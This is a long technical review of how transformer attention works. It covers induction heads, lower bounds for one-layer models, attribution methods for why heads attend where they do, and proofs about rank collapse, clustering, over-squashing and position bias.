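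In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) replaced each head's attention with its corpus-wide average for each pair of token types. Early in training, this made almost no difference to the loss of three Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at least for common tokens, so attention was doing little that a fixed table of token pairs could not. The substitution began to increase the loss around the time induction began.

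### The one-layer lower bound

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a single attention layer needs to be very large to do induction on long sequences. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, vectors of length $m$ and $p$ bits of precision solves the task for every sequence of length $n$ over a three-symbol alphabet, then

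$$hmp = \Omega(n)$$

so the product of the three must grow at least in proportion to the length. Two layers can do the task with a constant number of heads, a constant vector length and about $\log n$ bits, as long as the vocabulary is no larger than $n$.

The proof turns induction into a communication problem. Alice has $k$ secret bits, Bob wants one of them, and only Alice may send a message. They arrange a sequence in which each of Alice's bits follows a symbol chosen by Bob. Bob puts "?" before the bit he wants and 0 before the others, and the sequence ends with another "?". With bits 1, 0, 1, 0 and Bob wanting the third, this gives

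0 **1** 0 **0** ? **1** 0 **0** ?

where Alice's bits are in bold. A model that does induction must output 1 at the end, because 1 followed the earlier "?".

In a one-layer model, the keys and values at Alice's positions depend only on her bits and their positions, so she can compute their contribution to each head without knowing where Bob put the "?". For each head, she sends Bob a weighted average of her value vectors, which is $m$ numbers, and the logarithm of their total softmax weight. Bob adds the contribution of his own symbols and computes the answer. Alice's message takes $Chmp$ bits for some constant $C$, and it must contain at least $k$ bits because Bob could have asked for any of her $k$ bits. The sequence has length $n = 2k + 1$, so $hmp \ge (n-1)/2C$.

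This argument does not hold for two layers. After the first layer, the vector at each of Alice's bits can contain the symbol before it, so she can no longer compute her contribution without knowing what Bob chose.

The theorem holds for any function that computes queries, keys and values from a token and its position, and for any processing of each position afterwards, so adding a feed-forward block to the single layer doesn't help. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes a similar bound for recognising correctly nested brackets.

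But the theorem has little bearing on models and texts of ordinary size. In GPT-2 small, each layer has 12 heads, and each head copies 64 numbers. If one such layer used 16 bits of precision, and Alice rounded each number to $3p = 48$ bits as in the proof, her message would have 12 × 65 × 48 = 37,440 bits. The argument would then rule out a one-layer solution only for sequences of more than about 75,000 tokens, while GPT-2 reads at most 1,024. The theorem also requires the right answer on every sequence, and a language model only has to be right often. The evidence that ordinary one-layer models don't learn induction is mainly experimental. Besides the 2021 results, Sanford and colleagues cite Bietti and colleagues (2023), who found it hard to train one-layer transformers on the task but succeeded with two layers.

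### Where the two kinds of head sit

The previous-token head must be in an earlier layer than the induction head, but the mechanism doesn't require a particular layer. In each of three small models, Xu found one head with extreme attention to the previous token, at a different depth each time.

| Model | Layers | Strongest previous-token head | Relative depth | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
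| GPT-2-style, 124M | 12 | Layer 6, head 9 | 0.58 | 27,776 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | Layer 3, head 2 | 0.33 | 81,792 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | Layer 5, head 2 | 0.25 | 23,634 |

Selectivity is the attention to the previous token divided by the attention to a typical other token. (Xu's written formula instead divides by the attention each token would get if it were spread evenly, but on 256-token sequences that ratio could not exceed about 255.) Selectivity grows without limit as the previous token's share of attention approaches 1, so it exaggerates differences between heads that already attend almost entirely to that token. On a 256-token sequence, all three values correspond to giving the previous token about 99% of the attention or more.

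Xu suggests that transformers may regularly have a single near-perfect previous-token head. The larger models he tested make this less convincing, since Pythia 1B has two heads with selectivities above a million, one in layer 3 and one in layer 6.

Xu also removed the induction heads and, separately, the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads from three 16-layer models with about a billion active parameters each. The test used 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which A and B appeared together once and A appeared again at the end.

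| Model | Layers with induction heads | Accuracy | Without induction heads | Without previous-token heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4, 7, 7 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 2, 4, 12 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5, 7, 9, 12 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

Removing either group made induction fail, as the two-step account predicts. But the starting accuracies are very low. OLMo 1B fell from 20 correct answers to 1. The random comparison is also unstable in Pythia 1B. When Xu removed nine random sets of heads, each larger than the one in the table, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 36.05%. Removing heads can evidently raise accuracy a great deal for reasons unrelated to induction.

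OLMo 1B also shows that induction does not necessarily depend on a model's strongest previous-token head. In OLMo 1B that head is in layer 11, but removing only the two induction heads in layers 2 and 4 reduced accuracy to 0.05%. Those two heads can only use information from weaker previous-token heads in earlier layers.

In these three models, induction heads are spread over several layers. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) found all five induction heads in layer 12, counting from 0, of a 24-layer model with 114 million parameters that uses multi-head latent attention. The three strongest previous-token heads were in layers 2, 3 and 10. In multi-head latent attention, each layer compresses the vector at a position into a short code (128 numbers in this model), and all its heads compute their values and the content part of their keys from that code.

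S and colleagues suggest that sharing one code makes it efficient for induction heads to gather in the same layer. But they didn't train an otherwise identical model with ordinary attention, and they relied on the 2022 paper for their comparison with ordinary models. The induction heads they counted are also fairly weak, giving only 19–25% of their attention to the induction target, while the best previous-token heads give about 95% or more to the previous token. We can't tell from one small model whether the compression caused the clustering or whether another training run would have spread the heads out.

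### Why a head attended where it did

Attention maps can show that a head is an induction head without showing what it matched on. *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes this as the main remaining problem in understanding attention. The clearest induction heads in their 18-layer model were in layers 4 and 10.

Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs had the same gap. An attribution graph is a diagram of one prediction. Its nodes are features, such as "the name Sally", and its edges measure how much one feature contributed to a later one. To make the contributions add up, the method records the attention weights during a normal run and treats them as constants. A head's output is then a linear function of the vectors it copies from, so each feature has a definite share of the result. But because the weights are fixed,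 the graph doesn't explain why each head attended where it did.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. Replacing each position's vector with its features, plus a constant and an error, turns the attention score into

$$s_{qk} = \sum_{f,g} a_f\,b_g\,\big(u_f\,W_QW_K^\top u_g^\top\big) + \text{terms with the constants and errors}$$

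where $u_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, $a_f$ is its strength at the position that attends, and $b_g$ is the strength of feature $g$ at the position it attends to. Each term is a QK attribution, the amount that one pair of features adds to the score or subtracts from it. A researcher can then sort the pairs by size.

A second quantity, the head loading, gives each head's share of an edge in the graph. For a feature $s$ at one position and a feature $t$ at another in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

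$$L_h = a_s\,a_t\,A^h_{ts}\,\big(u_s\,W_V^hW_O^h\,u_t^\top\big)$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the strengths of the two features and $A^h_{ts}$ is the attention weight from $t$'s position to $s$'s. The loadings show which heads carried the edge, and the QK attributions then show why those heads attended there. Kamath and colleagues used features at every layer because otherwise an edge could pass through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers between its ends. The cost is that contributions through feed-forward blocks are no longer linear and may hold only for the particular prompt.

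### "Aunt Sally" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The older graph showed an edge from "Sally" to the output and little else.

With the new method, Kamath and colleagues found both steps of induction, in a looser form than the textbook one. In the first step, a group of heads copies "Aunt" to the first "Sally" and produces a feature for "the last token was Aunt". Most of these heads' attention score comes from a "first name" feature at "Sally" matching a "title before a name" feature at "Aunt", so they don't seem to select the previous position by its distance alone. The title feature also responds to words like "Mr.".

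In the second step, heads at the last "Aunt" attend to the first "Sally" because they favour names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues tested the second preference by weakening the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally". They did this only where the selected heads computed their keys, so the information these heads could copy stayed the same. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

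Getting this effect required changing about 3–10% of the model's heads. Freezing the attention of all other heads cut the number needed by more than half, which suggests that other heads normally compensate for the change.

One head can match on several things at once. When "Aunt Mary Sue" appeared earlier in the text and "Aunt Mary" came at the end, the "Mary" feature matched a "token after Mary" feature, and the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at one position matched the same feature at the other. "Mary" hardly interacted with "name of aunt or uncle", so the two matches added to the score separately. The first match is the literal comparison from the table above, and the second is based on meaning.

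### Choosing an answer and checking a fact

In another prompt, Haiku had to pick the year World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It answered "B". Here too, the old graph showed only that the model had copied "B" from the list.

Kamath and colleagues traced the model's choice of answer to heads that match a "correct answer" feature on an option's text with a feature at the end of the prompt that represents being about to answer a multiple-choice question. Part of the attention score didn't depend on the second feature, which suggests that the heads lean towards correct answers in any context. To test this mechanism, they weakened the "correct answer" feature on option B, and in further runs also added it to option A or C. The model's answer changed as they expected.

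Kamath and colleagues couldn't explain how Haiku knows the date. The "correct answer" feature depends on features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but the links between positions ran through the autoencoders' errors, so they couldn't trace those links.

A yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow shows most clearly why attention scores are worth studying. Similar features move from "banana" to the colour word whether the prompt says yellow or red, but different heads move them. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another set when it doesn't, so the comparison of colour and fruit happens in the attention score itself. When Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in only the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

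### Looser matching in deeper layers

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) looked at Haiku's attention heads on a wide range of text and found induction heads throughout the model. Those in early layers often copied literally, while those in the middle layers matched more loosely, for instance across languages, between opposites, or between the first items of two lists.

One such head helps with rhyme. From "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" because a feature for the "ea" sound at the end of a line matches a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break as a literal induction head would, although its matching is looser. The usual test for induction heads measures attention after an exact repeat of a token, so a survey based on it will undercount heads like this one.

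Luger and colleagues also found a use of key composition that is quite different from induction. In one text about Zambia, a middle-layer head attended from "Ivory", the start of "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word, "a", with a weight of 0.87. This weight depended on Zambia-related features that an earlier head had copied to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. The middle-layer head tends to attend between places that don't belong together, and when Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

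### What a score leaves out

QK attributions explain a score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. In the first example, "Sally" has a score of 5 and a weight of 0.98. If "laughed" also had a score of 5, the weight on "Sally" would fall to 0.50, even though its score and the feature pairs behind it would be the same. A full explanation therefore has to include why the head didn't attend elsewhere.

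Kamath and colleagues can also compute attributions for the other positions, including negative ones, but they have to find the important inhibitory effects by hand. Their analysis also leaves out position, so it doesn't show how the model repeats the most recent aunt when a text names several, as it usually should. In 2026, Luger and colleagues were still studying one pair of positions at a time. They point out that a head could follow a rule like "attend to A if present, otherwise B" just by giving A higher scores, and that their method would miss this rule.

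### Attention-causal communication

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the directions that a head matches on, without training an autoencoder. They search for the smallest sets of earlier components and directions such that the head would not have attended to a position if those components hadn't written in those directions.

In slides for the paper, titled *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, they measure a head's preference for a position by its score minus the average of the others:

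$$r_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{i-1}\sum_{k\le i,\;k\ne j} s_{ik}$$

They call this relative attention. They then use singular value decomposition to split the head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions, $W_QW_K^\top = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$. Each pair compares one direction at the attending position with one at the attended position, and a few pairs usually account for nearly all of $r_{ij}$. Because the residual stream is a sum, they can calculate how much each earlier head or feed-forward block added along those directions.

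However, an average only roughly approximates the softmax. Suppose one position has a score of 5 and 101 others have 0. Its relative attention is 5 and its weight is 0.60. Raising one of the others to 5 lowers the relative attention only to 4.95, but lowers the weight to 0.37.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with the real attention weight. The method treats each combination of an earlier component and a direction as a candidate signal, ranks the signals by their estimated effect on the weight, and removes them in that order until the weight drops below a threshold. It accounts for competing positions, but removing signals in rank order doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set.

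The resulting graphs are far smaller. In a test that asked models to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name, the average graph for Gemma-2 2B shrank from 7,086 edges to 215. Franco and colleagues then had a language model describe each signal and tested whether the description fitted texts where the signal was strong better than random texts. It did for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia 160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. The researchers acknowledge that this test is lenient, because a vague description can pass it.

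### Contrastive covariances

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that the researcher chooses. They collect queries together with two kinds of keys, some that match the query on that property and some that don't, while keeping everything else the same. For each kind they average the product of query and key, and then subtract:

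$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q^\top k \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q^\top k \mid \text{no match}]$$

For example, suppose queries and keys have two entries, each 1 or −1, and the first entry stores the property. The average product of the first entries is 1 for matching keys and −1 for the others. The second entries may be related as well, but equally so in both groups, so they cancel. This leaves

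$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has one nonzero direction, the first entry. With real vectors, a singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives both the number of dimensions that the property takes up and their directions.

Lee and colleagues checked this on single attention heads that they trained to find an item by two known properties. When the head had more dimensions than the two properties needed, the method recovered the right number of dimensions for each property. Swapping two keys' coordinates in the directions for both properties moved all the attention from one item to the other, while swapping their coordinates in the same number of random directions moved much less. Using the same method on Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, they also found directions for categories in heads that pick items of a requested kind from a list.

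When the two properties needed more dimensions than the head had, the trained head represented them in overlapping directions, and the method no longer recovered the right numbers. Lee and colleagues leave open how often this happens in real language models.

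## What proofs say about stacking attention layers

Some researchers start from the attention formula, rather than from heads in trained models, and prove what happens when a model applies the formula many times. Their proofs hold for any text, but each leaves out parts of a real transformer, and those parts often change the result.

### Repeated averaging

Suppose a causal head spreads its attention evenly over three tokens, so position 1 attends only to itself, position 2 gives 1/2 to each of the first two positions, and position 3 gives 1/3 to each of the three. Suppose also that each layer does nothing but replace every vector with this weighted average. After one layer, the first token makes up all of position 1's vector, half of position 2's and a third of position 3's. In the second layer, position 3 averages these three vectors, so the first token's share there rises to (1 + 1/2 +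 1/3)/3 = 11/18, or about 0.61. After three layers it is about 0.79.

Real models add attention's output to the old vector instead of replacing it. A simple approximation keeps half of the old vector at each layer and takes the other half from the average. The table gives the shares of the first, second and third tokens at the last position.

| Layers | Average only | Half the old vector kept |
|---|---|---|
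| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.79, 0.18, 0.04 | 0.45, 0.25, 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.89, 0.10, 0.01 | 0.56, 0.24, 0.20 |

The first token's share grows because every position can attend to it, while it can attend only to itself. Keeping half the old vector slows this growth, but with enough layers the share still approaches 1. The three positions also become more alike. After three layers of averaging alone, the first token's share is 1 at position 1, 0.88 at position 2 and 0.79 at position 3.

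### Rank collapse

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved a similar result for learned attention in *Attention is not all you need*. In networks with many heads per layer but no residual connections or feed-forward blocks, the matrix of token vectors approaches a rank-1 matrix in which every position has the same vector as depth increases. They call this rank collapse.

To measure how different the vectors are, they subtract the single vector that best approximates all of them and take the size $r$ of what is left. After $L$ layers,

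$$r_L \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\; r_0^{\,3^L}, \qquad c = \frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $d_{qk}$ is the length of the queries and keys, and $\beta$ is an upper limit on the size of the weights. Each layer therefore cubes the difference and multiplies it by $c$. If $c = 1$ and the difference starts at 0.5, the limit falls to 0.125, then 0.002, then less than 0.00000001. But if it starts at 2, the limit rises to 8 and then 512, which tells us nothing. The theorem guarantees collapse only for small enough weights and similar enough inputs, although Dong and colleagues saw collapse in practice well outside that range.

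The cubing comes from the attention weights. If all the vectors were identical, every position would have the same attention weights and compute the same average. As the vectors become more alike, the weights do too, so the next layer mixes the tokens more thoroughly.

This argument works only if every position can attend to every other, as in BERT. With a causal mask, position 2 averages over two tokens and position 3 over three, even when all the vectors are identical. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) gives a different proof that covers causal masks and sliding windows, in which each token can attend only to its neighbours. The proof requires at least one token that all the others can reach, directly or through other tokens. For a causal mask, the difference after $t$ layers is at most $C(1-\epsilon)^t$, where $C$ is a constant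 and $\epsilon$ is a lower limit on the attention weights that the mask allows. Sliding windows slow the collapse because information takes several layers to spread.

The guarantee is weak when attention is sharp. If the smallest weight were 0.00005, the bound would fall by less than 0.2% over 32 layers. The proof also assumes that the query and key matrices stay below a fixed size and that the value matrices don't amplify the vectors without limit. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) extends the 2021 theorem to another architecture and fills minor gaps in the original proof.

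*Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) shows that when a model has fully collapsed, so that all its vectors coincide, its best possible prediction at every position is the overall frequency of each token in the targets. Once the model makes that prediction, the gradients vanish, so training can't repair the collapse.

### What prevents collapse

Dong and colleagues tested their theory on BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, using 32 passages of 128 tokens. When they removed the residual connections, the vectors collapsed rapidly in both untrained and trained models. Feed-forward blocks alone did not help, but removing residual connections from a trained model also gives those blocks inputs unlike those they were trained on.

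With residual connections, information can skip any number of attention layers. In the half-kept example, after three layers, an eighth of the last position's content has skipped attention. Dong and colleagues suggest that transformers mostly rely on paths through few attention layers. In small models trained to memorise labels, sort letters or find the outer points of a set, paths through a single attention layer did much better than chance, while long paths did only a little better. The method takes the attention weights as given, so a one-layer path can still depend on earlier heads to determine which positions it attends to, as an induction head does. The results therefore don't show that the model could do without its other layers.

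Their proof that residual connections can prevent collapse only shows that suitable weights exist. The simplest example sets every value matrix to zero, so attention adds nothing. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) contains a more general theorem that, except in special cases, a layer of attention with residual connections but no feed-forward block increases the rank of the token matrix. However, a matrix can have full rank even when its rows are nearly identical. In the three-token example, the averaging matrix keeps rank 3 at every depth, with or without the old vectors, while its rows all approach (1, 0, 0).

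For feed-forward blocks, the 2021 paper proves a looser upper limit on the difference between vectors, which allows slower collapse but doesn't prove that it happens.

Dong and colleagues also argued that normalisation plays no role in preventing collapse. Wu and colleagues disproved this with an example of two tokens and evenly spread causal attention. Suppose the first token's vector is (0, 1), the second's is (−0.5, −0.866), and the value matrix turns $(a, b)$ into $(a, 2a+b)$. At position 2, one layer does the following:

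1. Attention averages the two vectors, giving (−0.25, 0.067).
2. The value matrix turns this into (−0.25, −0.433).
3. Normalisation rescales it to length 1, giving (−0.5, −0.866) again.

The value matrix cancels the pull of the first token, and normalisation restores the length lost in averaging, so the two vectors can stay apart however many layers are stacked. Without normalisation, the second vector would shrink and the first would gradually dominate. But Wu and colleagues also proved that, even with normalisation, the vectors collapse if the value matrices only rotate or reflect them and the starting vectors meet certain conditions. Neither result includes residual connections or feed-forward blocks.

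They then measured BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT on 3,000 excerpts from Wikipedia. The token matrices kept full rank at every layer, but the vectors pointed in increasingly similar directions. The theorems therefore correctly predict the general trend, but not its end point.

### Clusters before collapse

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, asked what happens on the way to collapse. They treat each token as a particle on a sphere and depth as continuous time. Each particle moves towards a weighted average of all the particles:

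$$\dot{x}_i = P_{x_i}\!\left(\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j} e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_j}\, x_j\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is a token's vector, rescaled to length 1, and $\dot{x}_i$ is its rate of change. $Z_i$ makes the attention weights sum to 1, $P_{x_i}$ keeps $x_i$ on the unit sphere, and $\beta$ controls how sharply attention focuses on similar tokens. The main simplification is that the query, key and value matrices are all the identity, so tokens attend most to those they resemble and always move towards them. The model also leaves out feed-forward blocks and masking.

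In three or more dimensions, tokens eventually gather at a single point from almost any starting arrangement. They first form several clusters, which then merge much more slowly because attention weights depend exponentially on how closely tokens align. When $\beta = 1$, a token gives 2.7 times as much weight to a token pointing in its own direction as to one at a right angle. When $\beta = 10$, it gives about 22,000 times as much, so separate clusters hardly affect each other.

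In *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024) proved that the tokens can stay near such an arrangement for an exponentially long time. In their simulations, the clusters merge in sudden steps separated by long pauses. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) reports the same behaviour with a causal mask. In one simulation, 200 tokens formed seven clusters by time 150 and had barely moved by time 500. The time to final collapse grows at least exponentially in $\sqrt{\beta}$. Since time stands for depth, a real model may run out of layers long before then, which would make the clusters more relevant to it than the final state.

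The 2023 paper's evidence from trained models comes from running ALBERT XLarge on a single Wikipedia paragraph. The share of token pairs pointing in nearly the same direction grew steadily through all 24 layers, and grew further when Geshkovski and colleagues ran the model for 48 layers. ALBERT is unusually close to the theory because it uses the same weights in every layer. Most language models learn different weights for each layer, so tokens that attract each other in one layer may move apart in the next.

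The choice of normalisation also affects how fast tokens converge. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, shows this in a simplified version where all pairs of tokens are at the same angle. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (2026) proves that with less restricted weights, tokens can keep moving in recurring patterns instead of settling. It also conjectures that temporary clusters in more general models may form around such patterns, so clusters in a trained model are not evidence that its tokens would eventually merge.

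### Over-squashing

Even if all the vectors stay different, the last position may not hold enough information about each token, and a language model predicts the next token from that position's final vector alone. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) studies how much this vector depends on each token. The paper uses the term over-squashing, which comes from research on graph networks, where information from many nodes has to pass through a narrow connection.

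The sum for two layers in the three-token example already shows the main idea. The first token's share, 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/9, has one term for each path to the last position: through position 1, through position 2, and directly to position 3 in the first layer. The second token has two paths and the third has only one. In general, the number of paths from position $i$ to position $n$ through $L$ layers is

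$$\binom{n-i+L-1}{L-1}$$

With 100 tokens and 10 layers, there are about 3.9 trillion paths from the first token and still only one from the last.

Each path counts according to the attention weights along it. Barbero and colleagues proved that the sensitivity of the final vector $y_n$ to a token's embedding $x_i$ is at most

$$\left\|\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial x_i}\right\| \le C\sum_{i\le k_1\le\cdots\le k_{L-1}\le n}\bar A^{(L)}_{n,k_{L-1}}\cdots\bar A^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

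where $C$ is a constant and $\bar A$ is the attention weight divided by a constant, plus 1 when a position attends to itself. The added 1 represents the residual connection. If the sum is small, the token has little effect on the final vector. If it is large, the token may have a large effect but doesn't have to, because contributions along different paths can cancel.

The proof replaces normalisation with constants and treats the attention weights as fixed. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) points out that this leaves out the queries and keys. This can matter because a token can affect the output by changing which positions a head attends to. In Kamath and colleagues' banana example, the attention score itself compared the fruit with its colour.

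One proposed remedy reduces the number of paths. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces the softmax with a function that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. If each position attends to at most $s$ of $n$ tokens, the number of paths grows like $s^L$ instead of $n^L$.

### Inputs that become almost indistinguishable

Barbero and colleagues also proved that two different texts can produce almost the same final vector. They compared a text with the same text plus one more copy of its last token. If the effect of position fades with distance, the two texts' final vectors become arbitrarily close as the text gets longer.

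Averaging shows why. If a text has 10 ones followed by a zero, the average is 10/11, or 0.91, and adding another zero lowers it to 10/12, or 0.83. With 2,000 ones, the averages are 0.9995 and 0.9990. These still differ, but bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many models use, rounds both to 1 because the values it can represent just below 1 are about 0.004 apart.

In Gemma 7B, once a string of 1s reached a length of about 50, adding another 1 changed the last-layer vector by little more than the smallest difference the number format could distinguish. This happened at longer lengths when the digits varied, and putting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart in a copying task. The theorem therefore describes a real problem for repetitive text but is much less informative about ordinary prose.

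Barbero and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5, a leading Google model from 2024. When they asked it for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" once the string reached about 300 digits. It did better when the zero came first, as the path count would suggest, and also when the digits alternated or the prompt included a warning that the answer might not be a one. Because the warning helped, the result suggests that the zero was not completely lost and that part of the problem was which digits the model attended to.

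In counting tasks, Gemini's errors grew quickly with length, and 100 was by far its most common answer. Softmax makes counting harder because its weights sum to 1, so the average of 5 identical vectors is the same as the average of 50. A causal mask and position information can make these averages differ, but the model still has to learn to use them to count. Barbero and colleagues didn't examine Gemini's internal vectors, so their results are consistent with their explanation but don't establish that collapse caused the errors.

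*Rep2Text* (2025) describes a more direct measure of what a single vector holds, using a decoder trained to reconstruct a text from the last token's vector at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B. The overlap between the original and reconstructed words, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.60 for 8-token texts to 0.36 for 64-token texts, though the general topic survived much better. With Llama-3.2-3B the overlap was 0.30 at both 128 and 256 tokens, so the loss levelled off. These figures are only a lower limit on the information present, since a better decoder might recover more. Later layers can also still attend to the earlier positions, so the model doesn't need to store the whole text in one vector by layer 10.

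### Causal masks and position encodings

In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that language models often answered questions less accurately when the relevant document was in the middle of a long prompt than when it was near the beginning or end. Researchers have tried to explain this "lost in the middle" problem using the same path sums.

Wu, Wang and colleagues proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) that in a causal model with attention alone, the first token's share of every position's content approaches 1 as layers are added, even with learned attention. A sliding window only delays this. If all tokens can attend to a fixed group at the start, the group's combined share approaches 1 instead.

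Position encodings can work against the mask. ALiBi, for example, subtracts an amount $m$ from the attention score for each position of distance. In one layer, attention then falls exponentially with distance $x$. But more distant tokens have more paths, so after $t+1$ layers the total influence is proportional, up to constant factors, to

$$\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-mx}$$

This is largest at a distance of about $t/(e^m-1)$. With $m = 0.5$, the peak is about 15 tokens back after 11 layers and 46 tokens back after 31. Wu and colleagues proved a similar trade-off for RoPE, the rotations Llama uses, but only in a simplified case that considers the slowest rotations.

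In small attention-only networks trained to look up labels, extra layers increased the bias towards early items, while both encodings shifted it towards recent ones. But in a trained language model, influence doesn't collapse onto the first token, and the 2025 paper leaves this difference as an open problem.

The theorem also doesn't explain attention sinks, although Wu and colleagues connect the two. A sink is a large weight within a single layer, and it may even help to limit mixing. In the three-token example, the last position's weight on the first token is only 1/3 in every layer, yet the first token's total share rises to 0.79.

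### Adding the residual stream

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, proposed a solution to the open problem. They write each layer as

$$R_t = (1-\lambda_t)I + \lambda_t A_t$$

where $A_t$ is the attention matrix, $I$ leaves every vector unchanged, and $\lambda_t$ is the share of the new vector that comes from attention. Under assumptions like those of the 2025 theorem, the first token takes over if the sum of all the $\lambda_t$ is infinite, and doesn't if the sum is finite.

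Keeping half the old vector therefore only delays collapse, since adding 1/2 forever gives an infinite sum. If attention's share fell as $1/t$, the sum would still be infinite but would grow very slowly, reaching only about 4.1 after 32 layers, compared with 16 for a constant half. A falling share is plausible in pre-norm models, where the residual stream grows and an addition of fixed size becomes a smaller fraction of it. We can't use the theorem to predict how a particular finite model behaves, because the sum over its layers is always finite.

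Herasimchyk and colleagues therefore measured the shares in ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and used them to predict each position's influence on the output. They compared the predictions with gradients, which measure how much the output responds to small changes in each token's embedding. The error is the average distance the predicted influence would have to move along the text to match the measured influence, as a fraction of the text's length. Across three sets of 256-token texts, the error averaged 0.62 when the predictions used attention alone, 0.60 when they assumed half the old vector was kept, and 0.09 when they used the measured shares. Most of the measured profiles were U-shaped, with the most influence at the start and end of the text.

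This is good evidence that the residual stream is the main thing missing from the earlier theory, but besides the architecture, the prediction uses shares from trained models and, for models with RoPE, their average attention patterns. Its advantage over a constant half also varied. On 2,048-token texts, the prediction's error was 0.14 for BLOOM 7B, compared with 0.15 for the constant, and 0.05 for Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 0.55.

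They also tested the theory by multiplying attention's output by 0.8 or 1.2 in every layer of six models. The theory correctly predicted whether influence at each end of the text would rise or fall in all 24 comparisons, although four of the changes were too small to distinguish from zero. It often overestimated the size of the changes. In BLOOM 7B, it predicted that weakening attention would raise the last 26 tokens' share of influence by 8.4 percentage points, but the measured increase was 2.3. The theory's prediction assumes attention patterns stay fixed, but in the real model they change too.

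### Before and after training

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that the U-shape exists before training. With random weights, attention is spread almost evenly, so the repeated-averaging example becomes a fairly good model of the whole network. For a long text and $H$ layers without residual connections, the influence at relative position $x$ is

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

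which rises steeply towards the start of the text. If each layer takes a share $\alpha$ from attention and keeps the rest, the last token also retains a separate share of $(1-\alpha)^H$. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters, the order of influence across 2,048 positions closely matched the theory, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing RoPE made almost no difference.

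Chowdhury calls the U-shape inevitable, but it depends on $\alpha$. After 24 layers, the last token's separate share is 0.29 if $\alpha = 0.05$ and less than one ten-millionth if $\alpha = 0.5$. The U-shape also disappears in the three-token table, where the middle token has the smallest share after two and three layers but the last token has the smallest after four. In real models, the middle is also less weak than the factorial implies, because residual connections let a middle token's information pass through attention just once, and these paths add $H\alpha(1-\alpha)^{H-1}$ to the density.

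After full training, the Qwen2 model's profile was still U-shaped, and the ratio of its highest to lowest influence had grown from about 100 to about 1,000. The profile also had sharp peaks at document boundaries, so influence depended on content as well as position. Chowdhury concludes that ordinary training doesn't overcome the architecture's bias. The U shape could also come from training data that rewards attention to the beginning and end. In Wu and colleagues' small networks, retrieval was worst in the middle only when the correct item in training was usually first or last.

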